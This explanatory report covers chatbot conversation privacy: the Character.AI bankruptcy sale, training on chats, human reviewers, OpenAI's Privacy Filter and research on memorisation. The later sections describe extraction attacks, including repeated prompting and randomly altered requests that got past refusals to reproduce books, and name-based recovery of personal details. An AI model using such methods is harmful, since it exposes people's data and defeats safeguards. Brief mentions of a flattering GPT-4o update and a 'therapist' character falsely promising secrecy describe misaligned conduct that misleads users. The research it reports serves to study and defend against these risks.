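A company that fails may sell its users' conversations to pay its debts. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and some users confided in characters presented as therapists or doctors. The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a court-supervised procedure for dealing with debts, in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It proposed to sell the platform together with the chat histories.

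The Character.AI chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Each chat is linked to a user profile that includes an internet address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score. Some chats concern self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that a "therapist" character told consumer groups testing it that anything they shared "stays just between you and me".

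American bankruptcy law limits such a sale if the privacy policy in effect when the company went bankrupt prohibited transferring personal data. The company must then either follow the policy or get the court's approval after an independent privacy ombudsman has reviewed the sale. Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia pointed to another line in the policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", and asked the court to reject the terms.

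Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder one day after the company was formed on 13 November 2026. The company offered $10 million in cash. Character.AI asked the court to keep the financial backer's name secret, according to court filings cited by Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that, under the November contract, chats would move to the buyer without further consent from users, and Character.AI's privacy promises would end when the sale closed. The attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to honour deletion requests and could resell the data. In EPIC's *AI Weekly*, Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, described bankruptcy as a "get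 out of all your privacy obligations free of charge" situation.

The objections had some effect. The judge had not required an ombudsman at the end of October, but a month later North Carolina's attorney general announced that the court had ordered one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). On 2 December, after the auction, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million and that the sale would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies selling user data "to a data buyer" and says the chats are moving with the service so that people can keep using their accounts.

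That argument has some merit, because users who want to keep their characters and histories would lose them if the company shut down or sold the software alone. But a buyer can run the service and also use the chats for something else, and a promise in a company announcement binds the buyer far less than a condition in a court order. The exclusion of minors also has gaps, because a child who gave a false age may have an adult account. The attorneys general asked for protection of chats that people wrote as minors, which would include people who have since turned 18. The announced exclusion covers "accounts of under-18 users", which might leave those people out.

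The sale includes Character.AI's models as well as its database. Jones argues that the court should postpone the sale until it knows how the company built those models, because the company may have trained them on data it had no right to collect. As of 5 December 2026, the sale needed the court's approval. A hearing was set for 7 and 8 December, and the sale was expected to close around the end of the month.

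The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, would get far more than the Times' lawyers did. The lawyers received de-identified conversations for use in one case under a protective order. Smirks and Pangs would receive named accounts with their histories, and under the November terms could use them for any lawful purpose.

### Advertising and personalisation

Advertising gives a company a reason to keep and analyse conversations even if it shares them with nobody outside. Meta announced in October 2025 that from that December it would use people's interactions with Meta AI to choose the content and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram, though not in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. OpenAI has advertising on its Free and Go plans, and Google has made a more limited promise about Gemini, so the rules differ across the three companies. Axios reports that all three are exploring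 ways to advertise in their chatbots.

The companies' assurance that advertisers do not see conversations is important, but advertisers can still infer something about what a person discussed. Suppose a chatbot shows an advertisement for a fertility clinic to people whose chats suggest they are trying to conceive. The clinic receives no chats, but when someone clicks the advertisement and gives their name on a form, the clinic can infer why that person saw it.

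Conversations also give a company more opportunity to influence a person than a list of search terms does. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told Axios that the more a system knows about someone, the more naturally it can ask for further private details. A company that earns money from advertising has an incentive to keep people talking, and longer conversations give it more information to personalise with. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far chatbot makers act on this incentive. Users can limit this information by deleting memories and using temporary chats.

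### Designs meant to keep nothing

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, is designed to run large models on servers without giving the company a copy of the conversation. Before sending a request, the phone or computer checks cryptographic evidence that the server is running software Apple has published for outside researchers to inspect. It then encrypts the request so that only servers passing that check can decrypt it. The server decrypts the request in memory, sends back an answer and discards the data. Apple left out the tools administrators normally use to log in to a server and inspect its activity, and it sends requests through another company's relay to hide the user's internet address.

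Meta has begun to offer something similar. In its Incognito Chat, Meta's servers process the question only to answer it and store no data, according to Axios.

In a temporary chat on an ordinary service, the company can read the text but promises to delete it. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to make it technically impossible for its own staff to read or keep the text, and it gives researchers a way to check this. This kind of design also leaves much less for a court to demand. The preservation order in the Times case did not affect OpenAI's zero-retention customers because there was no log to preserve, although their protection depended on a contract and OpenAI's own systems rather than on published software.

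No such design can guarantee complete secrecy, because the server must decrypt the request to answer it, and a flaw in the chip or the software could expose the text while the model is working. In 2025 academic researchers broke the protected memory of Intel and AMD server processors, which other companies use for similar services, by attaching cheap equipment to the machines. Such attacks need physical access, and Apple uses its own chips, but the research showed that hardware protection can fail. Ordinary users cannot inspect the server software, so they must rely on researchers to inspect it and report any faults.

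The protection also ends when data leaves the system. Axios points out that it does not apply when someone using Apple's assistant chooses to send a request to ChatGPT. If the user copies the answer into an email, the email provider has it. Anyone who can unlock the phone can read whatever the user saved there. A company can change its design in a later version, though publishing the software makes it harder to do so secretly.

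If a provider keeps no conversations, its answers are less personal and it has less evidence when it investigates abuse. A family trying to prove that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm would find no record on the provider's servers.

OpenAI said in November 2025 that it was developing encryption on the user's own device to make conversations inaccessible even to its staff. It was also developing automated systems to look for safety problems, and would still pass serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of human reviewers. OpenAI did not explain how it would get the relevant text out of the encrypted system.

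## How conversations are selected, read and used for training

If OpenAI encrypted conversations so that its own staff could not read them, training on them would be much harder. A developer has to read a conversation, or at least run software over it, to filter the text, rate the answers and make a training example. Most chatbot companies keep the text in a form they can read and put some of it through these steps.

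### Why developers want real conversations

Most pre-training text is finished writing, such as articles, manuals and books. Chatbot conversations are messier and can include vague requests, parts of spreadsheets and complaints that an answer missed the point. They show developers what people ask for and where the model goes wrong. For example, a user who rephrases a question has in effect marked the first answer as a failure.

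When Anthropic changed its terms in August 2025, it said that users' chats would improve Claude's coding, analysis and reasoning. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) also says the chats would improve safety by helping its detection systems flag fewer harmless conversations. A filter for dangerous requests needs examples of nurses and crime writers asking about poisons to avoid flagging them. Google also uses Gemini chats to learn which of its models should handle which kind of question.

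It is hard for outsiders to tell how much training on users' conversations improves a model. Cox calls the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations an important and overlooked part of how the models improve. But for more than two years, Anthropic offered Claude to the public while training on ordinary consumer chats only with users' explicit permission, and its models kept up with OpenAI's. Developers can also pay people to write prompts, or generate them with another model. Real conversations are probably a considerable advantage, but a company can build a good chatbot with few of them.

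### Which conversations are eligible

Whether a conversation can be used for training depends first on the type of account. Personal accounts are eligible, including paid ones, and business accounts mostly are not. ChatGPT Pro and Claude Max, the expensive personal plans, count as consumer accounts. Anthropic's consumer terms also cover Claude Code, its programming tool, when people use it through a personal plan, so a freelance programmer may be sending a client's code to Anthropic under those terms.

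A personal account can have separate settings for different kinds of material. Google trains on the text of Gemini chats, uploaded files and transcripts of spoken conversations while a setting called Keep activity is on. It uses the audio itself, live video and shared screens only if the user turns on a second setting. A photo sent to Gemini from Google Photos counts as an upload, so Google can use it. When Gemini operates other apps on an Android phone, it takes screenshots, which could show a banking app or a message from a friend. With Keep activity on, Google's reviewers look at these screenshots.

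Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini uses temporary chats for training. OpenAI's exclusion applies only "while they remain temporary", because saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, subject to the account's usual settings.

The companies then take a sample of conversations. Google's reviewers see "a subset of chats", and OpenAI sends "select portions of content" to outside firms for annotation and safety work. Neither company publishes the size of its sample or how it selects it.

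This rough estimate of how many conversations people read relies mostly on guesses. The June 2025 figures from Chatterji and colleagues imply about 2.65 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans, or 265 million conversations if each has ten messages. If 500 contractors each read 100 conversations a day, they read 50,000, or one in 5,300. If those were chosen at random and a user started five conversations a day, there would be a little under a 30% chance that someone reads at least one of them within a year. The real selection is probably not random, since a developer learns more from conversations that went badly.

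### Removing identifiers: OpenAI's Privacy Filter

After the companies unlink a conversation from the account, they run filters over the text. Google says its filters for Search history remove "a broad range of identifying info or sensitive personal information", but neither Google nor Anthropic gives an error rate. In April 2026, OpenAI released a version of its filtering tool, Privacy Filter, that anyone can download and test. Internally, OpenAI uses a version adapted to its own data.

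Privacy Filter is a small language model that OpenAI converted from predicting the next token to labelling the tokens in existing text. It looks for eight kinds of identifier: the names of private individuals, their addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates that identify someone, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. For each token, it estimates the probability that the token begins, continues or ends an identifier of a given kind, forms a whole one by itself, or belongs to none. This makes 33 possible labels, four for each kind plus "none". The filter takes into account up to 128 tokens on either side.

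A second step chooses the most probable sequence of labels for the whole text, allowing only labels that fit together. For example, a label for the end of a phone number must follow a label for its beginning. Software then replaces each labelled stretch with a placeholder. In OpenAI's example, an email about a product launch, the placeholders replace two names, an email address, a phone number, the launch date and a project file number. The date and file number don't identify anyone.

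OpenAI measured two things. Recall is the share of identifying text that the filter catches, and precision is the share of the masked text that really needed masking. Missed identifiers lower recall, and needless masking lowers precision. The model card that OpenAI (2026) published with the filter gives results for several collections of mostly artificial text:

| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
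| Large multilingual benchmark | 98% | 94% |
| Medical and legal questions, filter as released | 80% | 41% |
| Medical and legal questions, after further training on a tenth of the available examples | 96% | 96% |
| Short English sentences, with a clue such as "my home landline number" before the identifier | 86% | 95% |
| The same identifiers with no clue | 58% | 82% |
| Identifiers with unusual spacing | 63% | 70% |

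The medical and legal test understates the filter's precision because its labels count only the details of the person asking. Masking a relative's name is therefore scored as an error, although the sibling in the genetics letter would want their name masked. The low recall matters more for privacy, and OpenAI attributes it partly to the unusual account numbers in the test. The improvement after further training suggests that the internal version may do much better than the released one, but OpenAI has not published results for it.

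The filter detects some kinds of identifier much less reliably than others. When a clue came before the identifier, it caught 99% of the text in names but only 41% of the text in addresses. Without a clue, it caught 32% of the text in phone numbers. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon names, initials and names that follow regional customs, and that it may do worse on names that were rare in its training data. People with such names may therefore get less protection. OpenAI recommends that a person still check medical, legal and financial text, so someone else sees the details the filter was supposed to hide.

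Small error rates add up over a conversation. Suppose a filter catches each identifier 96% of the time, each catch is independent, and a conversation contains ten identifiers. The chance that the filter catches all ten is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, so about one conversation in three would reach the reviewer with at least one identifier showing. The chance of catching all ten rises to 82% if the filter catches each identifier 98% of the time, and falls to 11% if it catches each one 80% of the time.

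In practice, a filter's errors are not independent. A filter that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably fail each time it appears, so the misses are concentrated in fewer conversations. As a result, more conversations have all their personal data removed than the calculation suggests, but the remaining ones expose more. The people exposed in them often have unusual names, which makes them the easiest for a reader to look up.

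Even a filter that caught everything in its eight categories could leave identifying details in the text. The categories do not include diagnoses, jobs, employers or family relationships, and OpenAI designed the filter to keep context that is not strongly tied to a person. The invented message "I'm the only vet on the island and I've just started treatment for alcohol dependence" contains no name, number or address to remove, but anyone who knows the island would know who wrote it. Such context is difficult to remove because the conversation is often less useful without it. A reviewer could not judge whether advice on finding confidential treatment suited this person without knowing that they were a rural vet.

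When Google stores a user's location with a Gemini chat, it replaces the location with an area of more than three square kilometres that contains at least 1,000 users, which makes each user harder to single out. This works because location is a single, measurable item. It does not change place names that appear in the chat itself.

### The people who read the conversations

The review programme that Cox reported on in September 2026 is called Project Lily inside OpenAI. The documents Cox saw show its hundreds of contractors training the chatbot to flatter users and agree with them less, and to stop presenting itself as human. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the reviewers see no usernames, but do see, above the prompt, a summary of the user's memories that sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and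 where they may live.

Reviewers probably get the summary because, when ChatGPT uses its memory to write an answer, they need to see that memory to judge whether ChatGPT used it well. But the summary draws on other conversations, so a divorce mentioned in one chat and a profession mentioned in another may both appear above a third chat about a recipe. This also weakens the protection that sampling gives, because a reviewer who receives one conversation learns something about the others.

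Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company did not answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page. It does not deny the practice, or that some sensitive details get past its filters. It has not given a figure for how much personal data the reviewers see, and the leaked documents do not contain one.

OpenAI's help page on consumer data, as of 2 December 2026, gives four reasons why its staff or outside firms may read content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help users and fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. OpenAI says it logs all access and limits it to people who need it for their work. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review, and says it does so for users who have switched training on.

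Earlier accounts from people who reviewed Meta's chatbots suggest that the amount of personal data reviewers see varies by client. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, reports on Business Insider's interviews with four workers whom Meta hired through Alignerr and Outlier, two platforms that recruit people to train AI. The workers said they had seen real names, phone numbers, email addresses, selfies and explicit photos in chats, and that some users spoke to the AI as a friend or romantic partner. They said unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other technology companies.

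Four people's accounts cannot show how often this happened, and their comparison rests on their impressions of different projects. Meta's reply does not contradict them. A spokesperson told Fortune that Meta has strict policies on access, limits what personal information contractors see, and instructs them how to handle what they come across. The spokesperson added that contractors on personalisation projects may access certain personal information as part of their work.

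Meta's explanation and OpenAI's memory summaries point to the same difficulty. A company that wants its chatbot to adapt to each user has to check whether it adapts well, and the checker needs to know something about the user. Better redaction would make that check less useful. The companies could ask for volunteers, or pay testers to build up a history with the chatbot, but this would cost more and show them fewer of the situations real users bring.

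### What a rating does to a model

Google's reviewers assess whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. A developer can train a model directly on the suggested answers.

Training on ratings takes another step. In one widely used method, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the predicted probability that a reviewer prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), where *e* is about 2.718. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, this probability is 73%. If the reviewer chooses B, training raises B's score and lowers A's. After many such comparisons, the developer has the chatbot write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

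A single thumbs-up changes ChatGPT very little. Any effect comes from pooling it with many others, so it does not teach the model to please that particular user. The click can still matter a good deal for the user's privacy, because it also sends OpenAI the whole conversation, and Google collects even more. If a Gemini user with Keep activity off sends feedback, Google takes the last 24 hours of that person's chats, including uploads and data from connected apps, and people review the material. Someone who clicks thumbs-down because Gemini misread a blood test may also send Google a chat about a job application from the same morning.

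Pooled ratings can also encourage a model to flatter users, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI said in May 2025 that an update to GPT-4o, which it had withdrawn because the model flattered users, had included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Part of the contractors' work in Project Lily is to correct this fault.

What a model learns from a conversation depends on the stage of training at which the conversation is used. In pre-training, the model learns to predict every token, so it would be trained to reproduce the user's own words. In post-training, developers usually train the model to predict only the answer and treat the user's message as context. The model would then not be trained directly to predict the sibling's name in the genetics letter unless the chatbot repeated it, for example in a reply that begins by summarising the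 letter. OpenAI says in its overview of how it develops its models that different types of information may be used at different stages, but it does not assign users' chats to one of them. Suggested answers and ratings are used in post-training. Developers can also turn whole conversations into pre-training text, and users cannot tell whether a company has done so.

The flagged conversations that Anthropic uses to train its safety models probably carry less risk. Such a model typically returns a label or score rather than text, so it is less likely than a chatbot to repeat its training data.

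### Default settings and opt-outs

Until 28 August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users had explicitly enabled this, apart from cases such as feedback. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that under the new privacy policy, Anthropic may train on them unless users disable the setting. Anthropic describes the change as giving users a choice. New users select a preference when they sign up. Existing users saw a pop-up and had to select one by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude.

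Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. The policy is an opt-out because it allows training unless the user turns it off, but Anthropic also asked every user to choose instead of silently applying a default. The change applied to new chats and left old ones out unless the user resumed them, which is easy to do by accident.

In 2026, Google moved Search, Maps, Shopping, Translate and several other services to a new setting, Search Services History, which can also save images, files, audio and video that people upload. The change affected people who may not have thought of themselves as using an AI tool. According to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*, the new setting is on or off depending on whether the user's old Web & App Activity setting was on or off. In *The most dangerous change in Google's privacy policies newly announced*, Weinstein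 (2026) objected in June that Google would save uploaded media and train on it unless people had explicitly turned these settings off.

Copying an earlier choice respects people who had already refused. For everyone else, Google applied a decision about keeping search history to photographs. Someone who photographs a rash to search for its cause discloses something quite different from a typed query. Google does ask permission before it shows uploaded media to outside reviewers. Euronews (2026) reports that users can also turn off the saving of media and keep the rest of their history.

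Until the end of November 2026, people who kept their Google search history could not stop Google from training on the typed part of it. On 30 November, Google's *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026) announced a setting that lets them do so. It covers only future activity and will reach users over the coming months. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Lets You Opt Out Of AI Training For Google Search History*, found a new checkbox in only some accounts. Its label refers to the review of saved media, which is narrower than the control Google described, so the checkbox may be a different setting.

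In the European Union, Meta began training its AI in 2025 on people's conversations with Meta AI and on adults' public posts, according to Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025). People can object through a form. Meta does not use private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta may still process information about a person who has objected if someone else mentions them or shows them in a public image.

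The table sets out what the companies' own pages state, except that the last entry in the Meta row comes from Fortune's report.

| Service and date of terms | Trains by default? | How to opt out | What the opt-out leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, June to December 2026 | Yes, on personal accounts | Data controls in the settings, or "do not train on my content" in the privacy portal | Past training; conversations the user rates; reading for safety, support and legal reasons |
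| Claude, terms of August 2025 | The user chooses at sign-up; the policy allows training unless the user turns it off | Privacy settings, "Help Improve our AI models" | Models already trained and training already under way; feedback; flagged chats |
| Gemini, October 2026 | Yes for adults, as of the March 2025 notice | Turn off Keep activity | Chats already reviewed; feedback, with the last 24 hours of chats; safety review; the making of anonymised data |
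| Google Search and related services, November 2026 | Yes, if Web & App Activity was on | Turn off Search Services History, or use the new training control where available | History the user has not deleted; feedback |
| Meta AI in the EU, April 2025, updated March 2026 | Yes | Objection form | Messages that another person shares with the AI; mentions and public images posted by others |

In an older notice, Google said that Gemini's activity setting was on by default for users aged 18 or over and that younger users could turn it on.

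The opt-outs also treat older conversations differently. Suppose someone pastes the genetics letter into a chatbot on Monday and opts out on Tuesday. If the chatbot is Claude, the letter stays in any training run that has already started, but Anthropic will leave it out of later ones, according to its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. OpenAI promises only not to train on new conversations after an opt-out, so Monday's letter is not covered. If the person put the letter into Google Search instead, Google can keep using it until they delete it, according to its *Find & manage Search Services History*. With all three companies, it is safest to opt out and also delete the conversation, ideally before a reviewer reads it or a training run uses it.

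Opting out of training disables features in some products. With Keep activity off, Gemini cannot connect to Google Workspace, which includes email and stored files, or carry out tasks in a remote browser. These restrictions may have technical reasons, since a long task needs a record of what the agent has done, but a company can keep that record for the user without training on it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, let users keep their chat history while refusing training. Some settings are also easy to miss. OpenAI has a separate control for training on the full working environments of Codex, its programming agent, and neither the ChatGPT setting nor the privacy portal changes it.

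### Business services

OpenAI does not train by default on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or its healthcare version. The same applies to its API, which other firms use to build its models into their own software. Anthropic excludes Claude for Work, its government and education services and its API from training, including when customers reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. For accounts that people get through a school or university, Google does not train on Search history. It also does not train on the Gemini chats of those users who are under 18 and have left the activity setting off.

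Firms can ask for these terms because they buy many accounts, can switch providers, and owe confidentiality to their own customers. An individual subscriber has little bargaining power. The same person may therefore be better protected at work than at home, where they are more likely to receive letters about their own health and debts.

The exclusion is only a default. According to OpenAI's guidance for API customers, organisations can choose to share feedback, test data or API traffic with the company, which uses it to study usage, measure quality and inform training. An administrator decides this for a project or for the whole organisation. A patient who types symptoms into a clinic's booking assistant has no OpenAI account and no setting to change, so the clinic decides whether the patient's messages are shared.

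## What a trained model can reveal about the people in its data

If a clinic shares its patients' messages with an AI company that trains a model on them, someone using the model later might be able to extract them. The likelihood depends on the text, the model and the stage of training. Researchers have often measured it for web pages and books, but rarely for anything like a private conversation.

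### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

The probability a language model gives a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token in turn. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a 90% chance, the passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 99% per token, the probability is about 60%.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines a training passage as memorised if the model gives it an unusually high probability, which indicates that the weights encode information about it. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorised passage, and a model can memorise a passage that nobody manages to extract.

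The most common test of extraction comes from Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. They call a passage extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model reproduces it word for word when given only the *k* tokens that directly precede it in the training data. The model must pick the most probable token at every step, so the result is always yes or no. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, in which researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50. AI companies also use this test in the reports they publish with new models. The tester must already have the training text, so the test is a better measure of what a model has memorized than of what a stranger could extract from it.

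Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data, without recovering its contents. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a company trained a model only on messages to an HIV clinic, learning that someone's message was in the data would reveal that they had written to the clinic. Membership in the training data of a general chatbot reveals much less. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to Shokri and colleagues, who trained imitations of a model with and without a given record and compared how they behaved.

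A high probability does not prove memorisation, because a good model also gives high probabilities to text it has never seen. Cooper and colleagues show this with a published method of searching for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. They used it to make Meta's Llama 2 output a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The method also worked on a line of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after Meta had finished training the model. Llama 2 may have memorised the Gretzky line, but this result is not evidence that it did.

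To test whether a model was trained on a passage, Cooper and colleagues compare the passage's score with those of similar passages that cannot have been in the training data, such as Wikipedia entries written after training ended. If *m* of *N* comparison passages score at least as high as the tested passage, they calculate (1 + *m*) / (*N* + 1). With 999 comparison passages, four of which score as high, the result is 0.5%, meaning an unseen passage would score this high about once in 200 times.

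One study tested OLMo 2, a model whose developers published all its training data. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage, OLMo 2 completed the next ten tokens correctly for 7.5% of the passages in its training data and 1.8% of comparable passages outside it. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore ordinary guesses. Personal details are often short, so a model that outputs the right city, or an email address made of someone's first name and surname, may also have guessed.

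### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Carlini and colleagues gave the first large demonstration in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2, OpenAI's publicly available model. They ranked these by signs of memorisation, such as the model assigning a high probability to text that a compression program could not shrink much, and checked 1,800 of the most suspicious. Of these, 604 were memorised. Most were news, log files, licences and similar public text, but 46 contained the names of individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, about half of them for private people. Some passages came from a single document, though they usually appeared in it more than once.

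Two years later, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues tested a family of public models with up to 6 billion weights and estimated that the largest had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Extraction rose steadily with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appeared in the data and the length of the prompt. On a test set with many repeated passages, the largest model correctly completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

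Commercial chatbots can also reveal training data, even though post-training teaches them to answer questions instead of continuing text. In late 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that a simple repetitive instruction made ChatGPT abandon its conversational style and output text from pre-training. With about $200 of queries they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, counting a passage only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a very large collection of web text they had assembled. Nearly 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers.

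The personal details in these results came from the public web. Anyone can already find an email signature on a company's website by searching for it, although a model may reproduce it after its owner has taken it down.

### What makes a model memorise a passage

Each time a passage appears in training, the model becomes slightly more likely to produce it. A passage that appears a hundred times is reinforced about a hundred times, and training on other text does less to undo the effect. A model with more weights also has more room to store particular passages alongside general patterns of language.

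Studies of finished models cannot easily determine whether a sentence is easy to reproduce because it is simple or because it appeared often in the training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by training their own models and randomly choosing which extra texts to insert and how often. The inserted texts included court cases, book passages, artificial chats and invented biographies. Each biography contained nine details, such as a birthday, a university and an email address. Each text appeared between zero and 256 times. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion weights, and the training data contained 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

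The table gives the AUC for the largest model with the most training data. AUC is the probability that a membership test gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Times the text appeared in training | Biographies | Passages from little-known books |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
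| 4 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Wei and colleagues found that a biography that appeared only once in the training data was almost impossible to detect. They also tried to recover missing details from the biographies. When a biography had appeared 16 times in the smaller training set, an attacker who already knew most of it got the rest right almost every time. An attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse. The larger model memorised more at the same level of repetition, and training on more data made models memorise less.

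Timing also mattered. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. When they inserted them only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than if they had spread the texts throughout training.

Real data often repeats information, even when nobody meant to publish it. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) cites a count of about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in one release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Of these, 63% appeared on more than one page.

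Distinctive text is easier to recognise as memorised. A model can predict a common phrase from its general knowledge of language, so training on one more example changes little. It can predict an account number or an unusual surname only by storing something about it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that the texts easiest to identify as training data tended to be longer and to contain rarer words.

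A long number is harder to extract because every digit must be right. If a model gives the correct digit a 50% chance at each of eight positions, it will output the whole number only once in 256 attempts on average. Random guessing would succeed once in 100 million attempts, so the model has clearly learned something about the number, but someone who doesn't already know the number would have little reason to trust any single output.

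### Whole books from commercial models

Newer commercial models can still reproduce long stretches of their training data. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more if the reply roughly matched the real text. Gemini and Grok complied straight away. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. For the first Harry Potter novel, this took 258 versions with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

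Counting only long stretches of nearly identical text, the researchers recovered 95.8% of the novel from Claude, 76.8% from Gemini and 70.3% from Grok. They recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1 because it refused to continue after the first chapter. Claude produced almost the whole text of two books in copyright and two out of copyright, but most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

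These results all concern famous books. The web contains many copies of Harry Potter and quotations from it, but only one copy of a hospital letter may exist, so the experiment is more informative about safeguards than about whether models memorise personal data. Refusals and filters did not reliably stop these models from outputting memorised text, so a company cannot rely on them alone if a model has memorised personal details.

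### Getting post-training data out

Users' conversations may enter a model during post-training, the last stage of training, which uses much less data than pre-training. Two recent studies tested whether data from this stage can be extracted.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested models whose post-training data was public. The software around a chatbot marks where a user's turn begins, and a model usually first sees these markers during post-training. The researchers gave the model only the opening marker and let it continue. OLMo 2 then produced questions and answers, many of them very close to examples from its post-training set. The other model they tested reproduced some of its training questions word for word. This surprised the researchers because its developers had trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers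 and does not directly train the model to repeat text.

The extracted examples were maths problems and instructions, and contained no personal details. Barbero and colleagues counted a text as memorised if its meaning was close enough to a training example. When they compared wording instead, even allowing small differences, they found almost no matches, and they estimate that this comparison missed at least nine-tenths of what could be extracted. Their looser standard makes sense for a company worried about a competitor copying its training data, since a maths problem with different answer options is still useful, but it makes less sense for phone numbers, because a number with one wrong digit is useless to a stranger. The extraction method also requires control over the markers, which users of closed services such as ChatGPT do not normally have.

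Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, study a case closer to a user's conversation. They took medical and legal questions posted on the discussion site Reddit and extended them into longer chats, in which an invented user asked for help with an email to a doctor, an insurance question or a court filing. Each invented person had a name, an email address, a date of birth and a city, and appeared in two or three chats on average. Furukawa and Oprea then trained existing models further on these chats, a form of post-training called fine-tuning.

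An attacker who knew only a person's name then asked the model for the other details and took its 50 best guesses. The model could sometimes guess right without having seen the chats, so the researchers ran the same attack on the original model, which had not been trained on them. The table shows how often the 50 guesses included the right answer for the medical chats. It covers Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

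| Detail | Qwen2.5 before | Qwen2.5 after | Gemini before | Gemini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 11.1% | 15.7% | 2.9% | 8.1% |
| Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% | 5.5% | 13.2% |
| Date of birth | 0% | 0.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

The models clearly learned something about particular people from fine-tuning. But even with 50 guesses, an attacker would miss the right answer five times out of six. With five guesses at an email address, Qwen2.5 succeeded 4.6% of the time, up from 2.5% before fine-tuning. The models still almost never got a date of birth right, as one would expect when every digit must be correct.

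Attackers usually succeeded more often when they knew more about the target. For cities, the success rate rose to about 22% when the attacker also knew what kind of chats the model had trained on and how they were written. Larger models leaked more. When the attacker had a summary of the person's symptoms and five guesses at the email address, fine-tuning did not raise the success rate for a model with 3 billion weights, but it raised the rate by about 5 percentage points for a model with 7 billion and 14 points for one with 14 billion.

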